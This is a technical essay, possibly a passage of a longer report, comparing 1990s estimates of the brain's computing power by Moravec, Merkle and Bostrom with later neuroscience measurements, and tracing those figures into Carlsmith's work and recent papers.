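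The project met its own target for speed. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the enormous gains it had achieved by running many processors in parallel, which allowed it to reach 100 million logical inferences per second. He was also impressed by how much software the researchers had written. Yet the project did not produce the general intelligence that Moravec expected faster machines to make possible.

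Moravec could have said that these machines were still far too slow. Even if each inference took a thousand ordinary instructions, they would have run at 100,000 MIPS, a thousandth of his estimate for the brain. The project is therefore weak evidence about what happens when hardware reaches human level. It is better evidence against the idea that ability rises steadily with speed before that point, although a machine built for logic was unlikely to excel at the vision and movement that Moravec cared about.

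Duch also listed problems that he did not expect speed and memory to solve. Programs needed ways to represent complicated knowledge, time and space, and they needed a vast amount of common sense. Intelligence might also require a body. Simulating the brain would not avoid these problems, because researchers could model a few neurons well or many neurons crudely, and the crude models did not perform the same functions. He accepted that speed was necessary but thought it was only a small part of what AI needed.

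In reply, Moravec asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A human brain is only a thousand times larger than a mouse's, while AI researchers had been working with a hundred-millionth of the power he thought they needed. This is a strong argument that the early machines were too weak, but Duch had not denied that, and the comparison does not explain how a program should represent anything. Moravec left that to be worked out through the stages of robot evolution, so his reply depends on his argument that engineers can retrace those stages.

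### Running a mind and training one

Moravec expected learning to supply much of the missing knowledge. He observed in 1998 that programmers wrote robot programs by hand when the programs filled a few hundred thousand bytes, but that programs of tens of millions of bytes got most of their content from examples. Unlike an animal, which has to learn everything for itself, a program can learn once and pass on the result. Moravec predicted that large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, would work through huge sets of training examples under human supervision. The manufacturer would then copy the finished programs and settings into any number of robots with modest processors. Bostrom likewise argued that once one AI had mastered a field, others could load its synaptic weights and skip the training.

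Both men therefore knew that producing a mind and running one are separate jobs that might need very different computers. Yet their figures of 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second cover only running one. Neither estimated the total number of operations needed for training, which is needed to estimate when somebody could first afford to make such a mind.

Moravec's and Bostrom's figures allow a rough estimate of the computation needed to train a human-level AI. A person takes about twenty years, or 6 × 10^8 seconds, to grow up. At Moravec's 10^14 operations per second, an AI that learned as efficiently as a child would use about 6 × 10^22 operations, and at Bostrom's upper figure it would use a thousand times more. Training would take twenty years on human-equivalent hardware and about a week on Moravec's factory computer, which would be 1,000 times faster. If price rises in proportion to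 speed, the factory computer would cost about $1 million when the robot's human-equivalent computer cost $1,000.

A single successful training run would thus hardly push back the forecast date. But researchers would first have to find the right structure and learning rules, and each failed attempt might require another run. A thousand attempts in succession on the same factory computer would again take twenty years. The calculation also assumes that the machine learns as efficiently as a child, which Bostrom had reason to doubt. Researchers at the time usually trained neural networks with backpropagation, which adjusts each connection to reduce the error in the output. He wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, and that training time tended to rise dramatically as networks grew. A brain has more than ten million times as many neurons.

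## The inputs compared with later measurements

Neuroscientists have since measured or inferred most of the inputs to the hardware estimates. These inputs were easier to check than the guesses about software and training, which nobody could check at the time. In the table below, a dash means that the estimate did not use the input.

| Input | Moravec | Merkle | Bostrom | Later value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
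| Neurons in the brain | 10^11 | 10^10 to 10^12 | 10^11 | 8.6 × 10^10 |
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 | 5 × 10^14 | 3.3 × 10^14 in the neocortex |
| Average spikes per neuron per second | – | 10 | 100 | 0.16 to 4 |
| Counted for each signal | – | 1 operation | 5 bits | no agreed value |
| Results per optic nerve fibre per second | 10 | 100 | – | up to about 100 |
| Brain's power supply (watts) | – | 25, of which 10 usable | – | 22, of which 10 usable |

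Most of these guesses were within a factor of three of later measurements. The exception was the firing rate, which Merkle and Bostrom both set too high, Bostrom by a factor of at least 25.

### Neurons and synapses

The old figure of 100 billion neurons had no traceable source. According to BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?*, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel searched the literature for the original count and found that everyone thought someone else had made it. She then dissolved whole brains into a liquid, counted the nuclei that came from neurons, and got an average of 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, asked whether anyone knows the number. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended it against criticisms of the method and the small sample. The dispute hardly matters for the estimates of computing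 power, because going from 100 billion to 86 billion neurons lowers them by only 14%.

Synapses are too numerous to count across a whole brain, so anatomists count them in small samples and multiply by volume. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, collected such figures for the human neocortex, which covers 190,000 square millimetres, is 2.5 millimetres thick and has 700 million synapses in each cubic millimetre:

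190,000 × 2.5 × 7 × 10^8 ≈ 3.3 × 10^14 synapses

The brain outside the neocortex probably adds far fewer synapses than its number of neurons suggests. The neocortex has only 19 billion neurons, with an average of 17,500 synapses each. Most of the brain's other neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. A granule cell receives only about four excitatory inputs, according to *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012).

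Dividing the neocortex's synapses among all 86 billion neurons gives an average of about 3,900, so Bostrom's estimate of 5,000 was close. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes a 2024 simulation with 600 synapses per neuron as having five to ten times too few, which implies 3,000 to 6,000. Compared with the neocortical count, Bostrom's synapse total was about 1.5 times too high, Merkle's three times too high and Moravec's three times too low.

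### How often neurons fire

The firing rate is harder to measure, because an electrode samples a few cells and the estimates need an average over billions. The best evidence for the human brain comes from its energy consumption, which Merkle had used only to set a limit. When a neuron fires, ions flow through its membrane and the membranes of the cells it signals to, and pumps use ATP to push them back. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, calculated how much energy each of these steps uses in rodents. They attributed 47% of the energy to spikes, 34% to the effects on receiving cells and 13% to keeping resting neurons at their normal voltage.

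Lennie adapted their figures to the human neocortex and turned the calculation round, asking how many spikes its energy supply could support:

- From its consumption of glucose, the neocortex produces 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP per minute.
- Drugs that stop the ion pumps cut the brain's energy use by about half, so the pumps use 1.7 × 10^21 of these molecules.
- Maintaining the resting voltage of neurons and their supporting cells takes 1.3 × 10^21, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20 for spikes and their effects.
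- Pumping back the ions moved by one spike takes 2.2 × 10^9 molecules, and there are 1.9 × 10^10 neurons.

The result is 0.16 spikes per second, or about one spike per neuron every six seconds. It depends on a small difference between two large numbers. If maintaining the resting voltage took 10% less energy than Lennie supposed, the energy left for spikes would rise by a third. Lennie also tried fairly extreme assumptions that all reduced the energy each spike needed or increased the energy available, and the rate rose only to 0.94 spikes per second.

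One of the inputs turned out to be wrong. Attwell and Laughlin based the energy used by a spike on the giant axon of the squid, which lets in four times the minimum amount of sodium. Howarth and colleagues used newer measurements showing that neurons in the mammalian cortex let in only 24% more than the minimum. In their revised budget for rodents, spikes take 21% of signalling energy and the receptors on receiving cells take 50%. Making the same correction to Lennie's figures raises the average firing rate that the cortex's energy supply can support from 0.16 to about 0.22 spikes per second per neuron.

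Recordings give higher firing rates. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* cites individual rates from 0.15 to 16 spikes per second, with means between 1.5 and 4, and Howarth and colleagues assumed 4 for the rodent cortex. Recordings probably overstate the average, because experimenters find active neurons more easily than silent ones. Rodent rates may also be too high for humans, because the human cortex uses about a third as much glucose per gram as a rat's, and each spike in it takes 3.3 times as much energy. Four spikes per second is best treated as the top of the plausible range for humans, and the true average may well be below one.

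Bostrom assumed that all neurons fire 100 times a second on average. In monkeys performing a task, the neurons involved can briefly fire that fast. By Lennie's calculation, the neocortex would need 79 times its normal energy to sustain that average, about seven times what the whole body uses. At Merkle's 10 spikes per second, it would still need nearly four times the energy the entire brain normally gets.

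### The synapse counts recalculated

The next table recalculates the two synapse-count estimates using the later values. Merkle's column is in signals arriving at synapses and Bostrom's is in bits. Bostrom assumes five bits per signal, so his result is five times Merkle's even when every other input is the same.

| Inputs | Merkle (signals per second) | Bostrom (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| As published, unrounded | 10^16 | 2.5 × 10^17 |
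| Later synapse count only | 3.3 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^17 |
| 4 spikes per second only | 4 × 10^15 | 10^16 |
| 0.16 spikes per second only | 1.6 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^14 |
| Later synapse count and 4 spikes per second | 1.3 × 10^15 | 6.6 × 10^15 |
| Later synapse count and 0.16 spikes per second | 5.3 × 10^13 | 2.6 × 10^14 |

The firing rate is the only input that makes much difference to Bostrom's estimate. Correcting it lowers his figure by a factor of 25 to 625, while correcting the synapse count lowers it by a factor of 1.5. Which of Merkle's inputs matters more depends on the true firing rate. At 4 spikes per second, his error in the synapse count is slightly larger than his error in the rate, but at 0.16 spikes per second, the error in the rate is twenty times as large as the error in the synapse count.

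The number of signals may be lower still, because not every spike that reaches a synapse releases transmitter, the chemical that carries the signal across. Lennie assumed that half of them fail to. On that assumption, counting only successful transmissions would halve every figure in Merkle's column.

These corrections also shrink the 2,500-fold gap that Bostrom attributed to redundancy. With the later values, the gap is between 2.6-fold and 66-fold, mostly because of the corrected firing rate.

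Even with the lower counts, simulating the brain takes a lot of computation. Schons estimates that a fairly simple model neuron needs one to ten million operations per second, or between 9 × 10^16 and 9 × 10^17 for 86 billion neurons. Such a program has to keep updating a neuron's voltage while the neuron is silent, so the computation it needs falls much less than the number of spikes does. The 2024 simulation, by researchers at Fudan University, modelled all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors and ran at 1/120 of the brain's speed.

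Schons blames the slow pace of large simulations mainly on the time processors spend moving data, which operation counts leave out. Moving data can also take far more energy than arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that adding two 32-bit numbers can take about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10^-14 joules), while fetching them from memory can take some 64,000 times more.

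### What the brain's watts pay for

Merkle's guess of 10 watts of usable power was close to a later estimate. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) estimates 9.6 watts for the whole brain and 4.4 for the cortex, based on how much glucose they consume. Burning the same glucose would release about 22 watts, but cells capture only 44% of that energy as ATP.

Merkle treated all 10 watts as available for impulses, which was too generous. In the rodent budget of Howarth and colleagues, basic upkeep of the cells takes 25% of the energy, resting voltages 15%, synapses 44% and impulses only 16%. They assumed the 25% for upkeep, and other studies have put it as high as 50% for the whole brain. Lennie's estimate for humans is even lower, at about 13% for the ions moved by impulses and synaptic signals together.

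The brain also uses a good deal of energy to send signals over long distances. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) assigns 3.09 watts of ATP to the cortex's grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses, and 1.85 watts to the white matter, which consists mostly of long fibres. These figures support Merkle's point that communication constrains brains as well as chips. They only roughly separate communication from computation, since grey matter also has many short axons and white matter also needs energy for upkeep.

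### What the retina does

The main question about Moravec's method is whether 100 instructions per detection reproduce the work of the retina. Moravec listed five kinds of neuron in the retina. Markus Meister, a retina researcher at the California Institute of Technology, put the number of cell types at about a hundred in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019). He added that the retina probably uses almost every chemical messenger known in the brain. The retina also adjusts to the level of light and to the statistics of its surroundings over seconds or minutes. Moravec's count of instructions for finding edges and motion includes none of this.

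Performing more functions does not necessarily require much more computing. Meister said that a model with three variables captures adaptation to light about 80% correctly, and he expected ordinary image processing to account for most of the computation. He also said the retina's immediate response takes around ten milliseconds. That fits Merkle's rate of 100 results per second better than Moravec's 10, although a response time is not quite the same as a repetition rate.

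Current models explain about 80% of the variation in the signals the retina sends to the brain in response to natural scenes. They use "point neurons", which treat each cell as a single unit and ignore its shape. Natural scenes were harder to model than the spots and flashes used in laboratory tests, so simple edges are a poor test of a model.

In the extreme case, Meister said, a model of the whole retina would need one point neuron for every cell. Carlsmith's example of a simplified neuron takes 13,000 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), so 100 million of them would take 1.3 × 10^12, over a thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaled up to the brain, that is 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s by number of neurons, or 1.3 × 10^17 by volume with Moravec's multiplier of 100,000. Meister thought a model could probably use less computation, because the retina's regular structure allows one calculation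 to cover a whole population of cells. Moravec had relied on the same shortcut, so the computation needed to match the retina probably lies between his figure and 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Carlsmith notes that some estimates based on deep neural networks trained to imitate retinal neurons exceed 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of his main range, but he gives them very little weight.

Meister saw nothing particularly simplistic about the retina compared with other neural circuits, given its variety of cells and intricate wiring. His view is relevant to the complaint that the retina is too simple to represent the brain. Like Carlsmith, he thought scientists understand it so well because its inputs and outputs are clear. But he agreed that the retina learns less than other circuits, which was one of Carlsmith's concerns.

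He was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina, but only to set an upper limit. Like Bostrom, he thought the brain uses many unreliable neurons for work that reliable hardware could do with far fewer parts. He expected human-level AI to use methods better suited to silicon and to need less computing than the retina-based estimate. But he had not done the calculation himself and gave no figure for how much less.

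### One neuron as a network

The synapse-count method assumes that a neuron roughly adds up its inputs. Bostrom had worried in 1999 that signals might interact in the dendrites, and Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure how complicated a neuron's response to its inputs is. They used a detailed computer model of a large neuron from rat cortex, which divides the cell's branches into many small compartments, each with up to a dozen kinds of ion channel. They fed the model random patterns of signals and recorded when it fired. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict the firing from the same inputs, one millisecond at a time, and looked for a network large enough to do it well.

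An artificial network with a single hidden unit could imitate a very simple model neuron that sums its inputs and fires at a threshold, but the detailed model neuron needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. That network scored 0.991 on a test of spike prediction where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and it accounted for 95% of the variation in the cell's voltage. According to the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences' *In the Spotlight*, this amounts to about 600 to 900 artificial neurons for one real one.

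Most of the complexity came from one kind of receptor, NMDA, whose effect depends on the voltage around it and therefore on the activity of neighbouring synapses. After the experimenters removed NMDA receptors from the model, a network with a single layer of 128 units predicted its firing equally well. Human neurons may be more complicated than rat ones. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks of every size tested imitated a model of a human neuron less accurately than they did its rat counterpart.

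If every neuron in the brain needed such a network, the estimates from the 1990s would be far too low. The connections between seven layers of 128 channels involve about 98,000 multiplications and as many additions, even if each channel takes input from only one moment in the layer below. Repeating these every millisecond takes 2 × 10^8 operations per second. The 19 billion neurons of the neocortex would therefore need about 4 × 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 15 times Bostrom's unrounded upper figure. The full network would need more because it also takes input from earlier moments.

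The experiment does not show that the brain's function requires this much computation, and the researchers called their measure of complexity an upper bound. They tried only two types of network, and their training method might have missed a much smaller network that does equally well. They were also imitating a model of a cell, not a living one, and driving it with random signals that a brain might never produce. A network that has to match the model at every millisecond for any input may be reproducing much behaviour that the rest of the brain does not use. The Safra Center's summary leaves to future work the question of which of these abilities the brain uses.

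The experiment includes an example of unnecessary computation. The detailed model solves thousands of equations for the flow of current through the cell's branches, but the seven-layer network produces nearly the same output several orders of magnitude faster. An estimate of the computation needed for the neuron's function would therefore have been too high by that factor if it had been based on the detailed model, and another substitute might need even less computation than the network.

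Meister's correction for dendrites was much smaller. He said that two point neurons, one for the cell body and one for the distant tuft of branches, capture the behaviour of these cells fairly well with about twice the computation of one. He was describing the phenomena that neuroscientists have found so far, while Beniaguev and colleagues were trying to match every spike. Nobody knows how much of the difference matters for thinking, so the correction for dendrites could be a factor of anywhere from two to several hundred.

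### Which errors cancelled

Merkle's energy limit survives better than any of the other calculations, thanks to errors that offset one another. He assumed one synapse for each millimetre of axon. Lennie's figures for the cortex, 4 kilometres of axon and 700 million synapses in every cubic millimetre, imply about 175. But most of this axon lacks the insulation that Merkle assumed, and after the correction to the cost of spikes, an impulse uses about 30 times as much energy per millimetre as he calculated. If spikes also receive only 16% of the brain's usable power, the limit works out as follows:

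2 × 10^15 × 175 ÷ 30 × 0.16 ≈ 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second

Correcting the three large errors does not change the estimate, because they cancel out. The 16% share comes from rodents at 4 spikes per second, and using Lennie's smaller share for humans would make the limit roughly ten times lower. Merkle's figure works as a maximum with either share.

His estimate from counting synapses was between 8 and 190 times too high because he overestimated both the number of synapses and the firing rate. The corrected estimate falls below his energy limit, so his two results no longer contradict each other.

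Bostrom's 10^17 is far too high as a count of the bits that cross synapses, because his firing rate is too high and no other error offsets it. It is much more reasonable as an estimate of the computing needed to simulate simplified neurons, which is what he wanted it for. His inputs give 2.5 million operations per second for each neuron, well within Schons's range of one to ten million. He assumed that every neuron fires constantly, which accidentally allowed for the work a program does on silent neurons.

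Merkle's faster rate for the retina would raise Moravec's 1998 estimate from 10^14 to 10^15 instructions per second. Scaling by the measured number of neurons instead of by volume would lower the original estimate to about 9 × 10^12. Better counts of neurons cannot settle whether volume or number of neurons is the right basis for scaling.

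## Shared assumptions and their passage into later estimates

New measurements can correct the inputs to an estimate, but every estimate also depends on assumptions about what to count. Merkle, Moravec and Bostrom made mostly the same assumptions, and later authors adopted many of them along with the estimates.

### What the authors took for granted

All three summed up the brain's computing power as a single speed. They also considered memory, but none estimated how fast a computer would have to move data between its parts. A simulation that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran in 2005 shows why speed alone is not enough. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) report in *Whole Brain Emulation* that the model had 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses, and that 27 processors took 50 days to simulate one second of activity. Carlsmith adds that Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to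 store the synapse strengths, so his program had to generate the connections again at every step. This method would not work for a copy of a particular person's brain, because no formula generates a real person's connections.

A single figure for the brain's speed is useful only if different kinds of operation are roughly interchangeable. Bostrom counted each bit as one operation, but Robert Freitas, who wrote *Nanomedicine*, had counted many bits as one operation in 1996. According to Carlsmith, Freitas multiplied 10^10 neurons by 1,000 synapses and 10 signals per second to get 10^14 bits per second. He then divided by 64, the number of bits that a large supercomputer handles at once, and got about 10^12 floating-point operations per second. The same division would reduce Bostrom's 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second to about 4 × 10^15 operations per second.

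Converting between MIPS and FLOP/s is unreliable even for computers. Sandberg and Bostrom compared both ratings for real machines and found that they generally rise together, but that the ratio between them varies by a factor of at least 100. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg admitted that his comparisons of such figures were "apples-to-oranges" but defended them as good enough for orders of magnitude.

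Merkle and Bostrom also assumed that spikes and synapses carry nearly all the information that matters. Moravec did not need this assumption, because his comparison with the retina includes whatever retinal cells do. Some brain cells also signal by releasing gases that spread through the surrounding tissue, and some pass electrical signals directly to their neighbours. Glia, the brain's other cells, are about as numerous as neurons and may also do some processing.

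Bostrom dismissed such mechanisms in a note, and Carlsmith later made a fuller case for leaving them out. He found each of them slower than ordinary signalling, less precisely targeted, less common, or less clearly relevant to brain function. A slow process can be essential to thought and still take little computing. Updating one chemical level per neuron once a second takes 10^11 updates per second, while by Carlsmith's figures the brain's synapses receive at least 10^13 signals per second.

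Merkle and Bostrom also assumed that a simple calculation could stand in for each signal. Moravec went further and expected one efficient program to replace a thousand neurons. Nobody has confirmed even the more modest assumption in a whole animal. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what its nervous system does. The models may fail because researchers lack measurements, such as the strength of each connection, rather than because the simulated neurons are too simple.

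Some of the experts Carlsmith interviewed start from a simple model that has had some success and ask for evidence that it needs more detail, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. There is too little evidence to satisfy either group, so an expert's starting point largely determines the estimate. Bostrom started from a simple model of the neuron, while Leitl assumed the worst case and started from a complicated one.

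The estimates cover the compute needed to run a mind but not to train it, and training can take far more. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image-recognition network uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture, but training it took 10^19.

### How many separate results?

The bottom of Merkle's range, both of Moravec's estimates and the bottom of Bostrom's range all lie between 10^13 and 10^14, but these figures are not independent. Bostrom's 10^14 is Moravec's number, so citing both men for it counts one calculation twice. Merkle did his own arithmetic for the retina, but he used Moravec's method and received comments from him.

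Sandberg and Hanson both commented publicly on Moravec's paper, and Bostrom thanked them for suggestions on drafts of his own. Even so, Bostrom's paper misstated how Moravec had scaled up from the retina. Moravec explained in a March 1998 reply to Sandberg that he had scaled by volume, but Bostrom's revision that October still said he had multiplied by the number of neurons.

These writers also disagreed with one another. Moravec rejected the method of counting nerve signals, which Merkle and Bostrom used for their highest figures, and Sandberg's estimate was a hundred times higher than Moravec's.

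Agreement between related estimates is weaker evidence because they can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose that each of three estimates is typically wrong by 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 30. If their errors are unrelated, averaging the exponents reduces the typical error to 1.5 ÷ √3, or about 0.87 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of 7. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the typical error of the average is:

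1.5 × √(0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 3) ≈ 1.4 orders of magnitude

That is a factor of 25, hardly better than a single estimate. The correlation of 0.8 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure the real correlation without knowing the correct estimate.

More estimates based on synapse counts do not add much evidence, because they share the same basic approach. One example is Kurzweil's 1999 figure of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (Kurzweil 1992) had already derived it from 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. Carlsmith groups the estimates by Merkle, Freitas, Bostrom, Kurzweil and five others as versions of this approach. They range from 10^12 to 10^17, mainly because they assume different synapse counts and firing rates. He concludes that if the basic approach is wrong, none of them is a good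 guide.

Merkle's energy limit is the most independent check from the period. Merkle calculated it from the brain's power supply and the electrical properties of nerve membranes, so errors in neuron or synapse counts do not affect it. But it is only an upper limit, so an estimate below it may still be wrong.

### From estimates to units

Freitas and Merkle returned to the subject in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). They gave 10^13 to 10^15 floating-point operations per second as a conservative estimate for human-equivalent computing, and said various methods produce a wider range of 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. The bottom of the wider range matches the low end of Merkle's retina calculation, and the top matches Bostrom's upper figure.

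The conservative range given for the brain in 2004 was used to show that a machine can copy itself, or do useful work in the body, with far less computing than intelligence requires. An artificial red blood cell was allowed about 10^3 operations per second and an artificial white one about 10^6, so even a hundredfold error in the estimate for the brain would not have changed the conclusion. However, the 2004 range is in floating-point operations, whereas Merkle counted synapse operations and analog additions in 1989, and no conversion between these units is given.

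J. Storrs Hall, the founder of sci.nanotech, turned the estimates into units of measurement in his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. The Foresight Institute's *HEPP* reprints the passage and takes its title from his abbreviation for "human equivalent processing power". Hall multiplied maximums of 10^11 neurons, 10,000 connections each, and 100 spikes per second to get 10^17. He reduced this to 10^16 because all three inputs were maximums and the brain does not run at full capacity, and he named the result the Kurzweil HEPP.

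The Moravec HEPP is 10^13.5, halfway between Moravec's two estimates on a logarithmic scale. Hall again justified the averaging by saying that the brain does not run at full capacity. That is a poor reason, because the two estimates differ only in how Moravec scaled up from the retina, which has nothing to do with how hard the brain works. The Minsky HEPP is 10^11, the speed of a top-end personal computer in 2007. Hall chose it because Marvin Minsky thought existing machines were fast enough.

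### Many levels of detail

In May 2007 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held a workshop on whole brain emulation. Merkle, Freitas, Leitl and Hanson took part, and Sandberg and Bostrom published the resulting report the following year. They still multiplied the number of parts by the operations for each part and the updates per second, using Merkle's figure of 10^15 synapses, but they repeated the calculation at different levels of biological detail. The table gives five of these levels.

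| Level of detail | Parts | Operations per part at each update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 100 | 10^15 |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10^18 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10^15 compartments | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| Chemicals within neurons | 10^18 quantities | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^25 |
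| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 1,000 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

The report's arithmetic is rough. Carlsmith noticed that its inputs for spiking neurons multiply to 10^19, which doesn't match the stated result. An appendix gives 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for a brain of 10^11 neurons, each with 10,000 compartments that follow the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. This figure counts 1,200 operations per second for each compartment, but the model requires 1,200 per millisecond, so the total should be 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

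In the same appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom place Moravec's estimate at the level of groups of neurons, Kurzweil's 1999 estimate at spiking neurons and Bostrom's earlier 10^17 at electrical activity within neurons. Each is lower than the appendix's figure for the same level, by a factor of 10 for Moravec, 50 for Kurzweil and 100,000 for Bostrom. Bostrom's paper assumed simplified neurons, so his estimate fits the spiking neuron level better, where the difference is only tenfold.

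The new figures are higher partly because the program updates every part at every step, whether or not a signal has arrived. Sandberg and Bostrom quote a formula for the cost of simulating one second of activity in this way:

cost = u × N ÷ t + s × F × N × p

A program that simulates 10^11 neurons in steps of a tenth of a millisecond makes 10^15 neuron updates per simulated second. If each neuron fires once per second and has 10,000 synapses, the program also makes 10^15 deliveries of spikes to synapses in that second. An update usually takes more computation than a delivery, so at these values most of the computation does not depend on how often neurons fire. Bostrom's 1998 calculation covered only the deliveries.

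Sandberg and Bostrom did not know which level of detail was necessary. In an informal poll at the workshop, participants put it somewhere between spiking neurons and the chemicals inside them, which would take 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Carlsmith cautions that they were probably not a representative sample. That whole range is above Bostrom's 10^17, but the participants were considering what it takes to copy a brain, a harder task than imitating its behaviour, which is what Moravec had proposed.

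Sandberg and Bostrom kept two older arguments. Merkle had claimed in 1989 that people could copy a brain without understanding its overall design, and they made this an explicit hypothesis. They proposed that an emulation needs only a database of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. They also repeated Bostrom's defence of rough numbers, writing that a tenfold increase in complexity adds only about five years to the predicted date.

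### Carlsmith's methods

Carlsmith also changed the question to how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks. He doubted that any single number of FLOP/s is "equivalent" to the brain, and compared the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. A builder can sensibly ask how many bricks would be enough for a bridge that does the same job. Building one would show that its bricks were enough, but a better design might use fewer.

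The next table matches his methods to the earlier ones.

| Earlier method | Carlsmith's method | Carlsmith's result (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse count | Mechanistic | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina scaling | Functional | 10^12 to 10^15 from Moravec's figure, 10^16 to 10^20 from neural networks |
| Merkle's energy limit | Mechanistic, as another way to count signals | – |
| None | Limit, from Landauer's principle | at most 7 × 10^21 |

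The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed for ordinary signalling, learning and everything else that cells do to influence one another. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, set out the main calculation:

- The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so synapses receive 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second.
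- A simple model uses about one operation per signal. Allowing up to 100 for possible complications gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
- Deciding whether each of 10^11 neurons fires takes between 100 and a million operations per second, which also gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

He thought learning would probably fit within the same range, but considered it a significant source of uncertainty.

For the functional method, he reused Moravec's estimate of a billion calculations per second for the retina and multiplied it by 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether the scaling used neurons, synapses, volume, mass or energy. Moravec's count left out some things the retina does, such as anticipating movement and signalling when something expected does not appear. Neural networks that imitate more of the retina's behaviour need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, and scaling up those figures produces the much higher range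 in the table.

The limit method divides the brain's power by Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit, whereas Merkle had used the energy of a nerve impulse. Carlsmith found few earlier attempts to set an upper limit on the brain's computation in this way. One, by Sandberg in 2016, gave about 1.6 × 10^22 erasures per second. This is more than twice Carlsmith's limit because Sandberg assumed 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, less than half the minimum at body temperature.

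Carlsmith also discusses a fourth method, based on communication. AI Impacts had estimated how many signals cross synapses per second and presented this as a relatively independent complement to estimates of computing. Combining that estimate with the ratio of communication to computing in real machines gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The ratio is new information, but AI Impacts still multiplied the number of synapses by the firing rate, so an error in either number would affect both this method and the mechanistic one.

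Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Recent authors have usually chosen a figure from this literature instead of making a new estimate. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s as its human benchmark to estimate how many digital minds could exist. But Carlsmith's estimate concerns task performance and explicitly leaves out consciousness and moral status, so a computer that meets his standard might not have a mind in the sense that matters for such a count.

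*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which measures the computing power of civilisations, uses 10^16 FLOP/s for one brain, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17 from the literature. Like Merkle's synapse count, this treats a signal at a synapse as one operation. The paper puts the cortex at 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so 10^16 operations per second would require 10 to 100 signals per second at each synapse. Merkle and Bostrom assumed the same rates, which are far above later measurements. The paper uses "brain-equivalents" as a convenient reference unit, much as Hall had done, and does not claim that 10^16 FLOP/s would reproduce a mind.

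Another recent estimate uses the fastest possible firing rate, which Leitl also habitually designed for. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), which covers a computer design modelled on neurons, estimates that the brain performs between 8.6 × 10^16 and 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That corresponds to 86 billion neurons, each firing 1,000 to 2,000 times per second and using 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike. The firing rate is based on the brief pause a neuron needs after each spike. At an average of one spike per second, the same method would give only 8.6 × 10^13 to 8.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

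The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Schons and colleagues, is the most direct descendant of the 2008 report. It describes hardware requirements as "radically uncertain" and cites Sandberg and Bostrom's range from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, leaving out their figure for single molecules. It bases its own estimates on operations counted from the numbers of neurons and synapses. It also keeps the earlier distinction between running a model and producing one, excluding the computing needed to fit the model to experimental data. The institutional connection also continues, as the project's web page lists the Foresight Institute among its funders and carries an endorsement from Sandberg.

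### Inherited numbers or the same biology?

Merkle's and Bostrom's ranges together run from 10^13 to 10^17, the same range that Carlsmith found plausible more than twenty years later. Either the later writers inherited the assumptions behind the earlier estimates, or they reached similar results because they were working from the same biology.

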